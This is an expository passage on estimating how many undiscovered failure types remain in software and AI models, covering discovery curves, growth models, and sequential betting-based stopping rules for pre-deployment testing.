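Security researchers have argued about a rougher version of the question, whether vulnerabilities are *sparse* or *dense*. Dan Geer raised it in a 2014 conference speech suggesting that the US government buy up vulnerabilities and make them public. Bruce Schneier discussed it the same year in connection with intelligence agencies that keep the vulnerabilities they find secret. Buying and publishing vulnerabilities makes sense only if they are sparse. Fixing one of a program's 20 vulnerabilities removes 5% of them and may well take away an attacker's only way in, but fixing one of 20,000 makes practically no difference because the attacker can easily find another.

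The AI-led search of Firefox in 2026 suggests that estimates of the remaining defects depend on the search method. It found hundreds of vulnerabilities, although the modest monthly totals of security fixes in 2025 could have suggested that few were left. One of the bugs that Mozilla made public was in code that its own staff and outside researchers had already fuzzed extensively. In Böhme's terms, the new search found species that the earlier methods hardly ever sampled, and no statistics about the earlier finds could have predicted them.

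The supply of bugs may still be limited. If it is, people who search separately should report the same bugs more and more often, by the logic of capture and recapture. But such duplicates would be weak evidence of a limit, because the searchers may be using similar models on the same files. They would then keep finding the same bugs and missing the same others, as the two testers did with the easy and hard bugs.

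Changing the search method can have the same effect on a network, as when newly trained attackers beat the Go programs that had withstood the known attacks.

### Whether the curves flatten

To see whether new types of failure are running out, an engineer can plot the number of types found against the number of failures examined. If this *discovery curve* flattens, the remaining types are rare, at least for that way of grouping failures and searching for them.

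For language models, researchers usually publish only the final number of failure types. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mostly by independent researchers, notes that published lists typically contain 8 to 20 types, based on roughly 10,000 to 300,000 failures. One such list sorts the failures of 83 models into 17 categories. The preprint points out that these totals don't show how the number of types grew as researchers examined more failures. It says the missing test is to count the types in smaller samples of the same failures.

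Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures. They contrast this with a *power law*, which describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a text. If 10,000 failures contain 17 types, the two assumptions lead to very different forecasts:

| Failures examined | Types, logarithmic growth | Types, power law (square root) |
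|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 26 | 170 |

Under logarithmic growth, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures. Neither curve ever becomes completely flat. Arbuzov and colleagues assume a ceiling for a system with a narrow and stable purpose, such as reviewing one kind of contract, but don't claim to have measured it. They argue that a model that people can use for anything has no ceiling.

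Lists may also be short because their categories are broad. The preprint cites a finding that two types of error account for 86% of failures on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. One of the two is AssertionError, which Python typically reports when a test finds a wrong result, whatever the cause.

The few curves that researchers have measured disagree, partly because they measure different quantities. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports how many tests it takes to expose faulty formal specifications written by language models. Its curves flatten after about 25 to 50 tests, though further tests still catch a few more. This shows that a modest number of tests usually reveals whether a specification is faulty. The curves don't count the types of fault, and one failed test is enough to reject a specification, even if it has ten faults.

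*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) describes a program that keeps generating new questions to find a model's weaknesses. In a test about cultural politeness, a score that rewards questions for being difficult and different from each other rose smoothly as the number of questions grew. The researchers found no sign that the questions were becoming repetitive, so the score had not levelled off when they stopped.

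*ProbeLLM* (2026) compares different models instead of following one model over time. Models with higher error rates have more failure clusters (correlation 0.864), which the researchers take as evidence that weaker models fail in more varied ways. But a larger set of failures usually contains more clusters. A fairer comparison would count the clusters in an equal number of failures from each model.

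*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in using the ordinary Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop testing. A developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. The paper's method gives an upper limit that has a 95% probability of holding throughout testing, so the developer can stop at any time.

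The method works like a bet. Suppose a gambler bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below 10% per session. Each session without a new type multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and each new type multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance is exactly 10%, the average result is

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1,

so the game is fair. If the true chance is higher, the gambler loses on average. In a game that doesn't favour the player, the probability of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20. A gambler who does so has therefore shown with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below 10%. This takes 62 sessions in a row without a new type, or more if new types keep interrupting the run. Early in testing, new types are common and would ruin the gambler, so the method divides the money among many gamblers who start at different times and use different stakes.

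Li and colleagues tried this on records of 5,001 sessions in which AI agents wrote code for real users. An automatic judge had given 1,033 of the sessions low marks. A newer model looked for specific failures in these sessions and described them, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of finding a new type in another session was below 10%.

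There were fewer than two low-scoring sessions per type, so new types were evidently still common. A limit of 10% on the chance of a new type per session is also weak. At most about 21% of the sessions contained a failure, so the limit allows nearly half of all further failures to be of an unseen type.

Even this result depends on how the researchers drew the sessions. They sampled with replacement from a fixed set of 4,961, so they had to stop finding new types eventually, whereas users of a released agent keep bringing tasks that are not in any fixed set.
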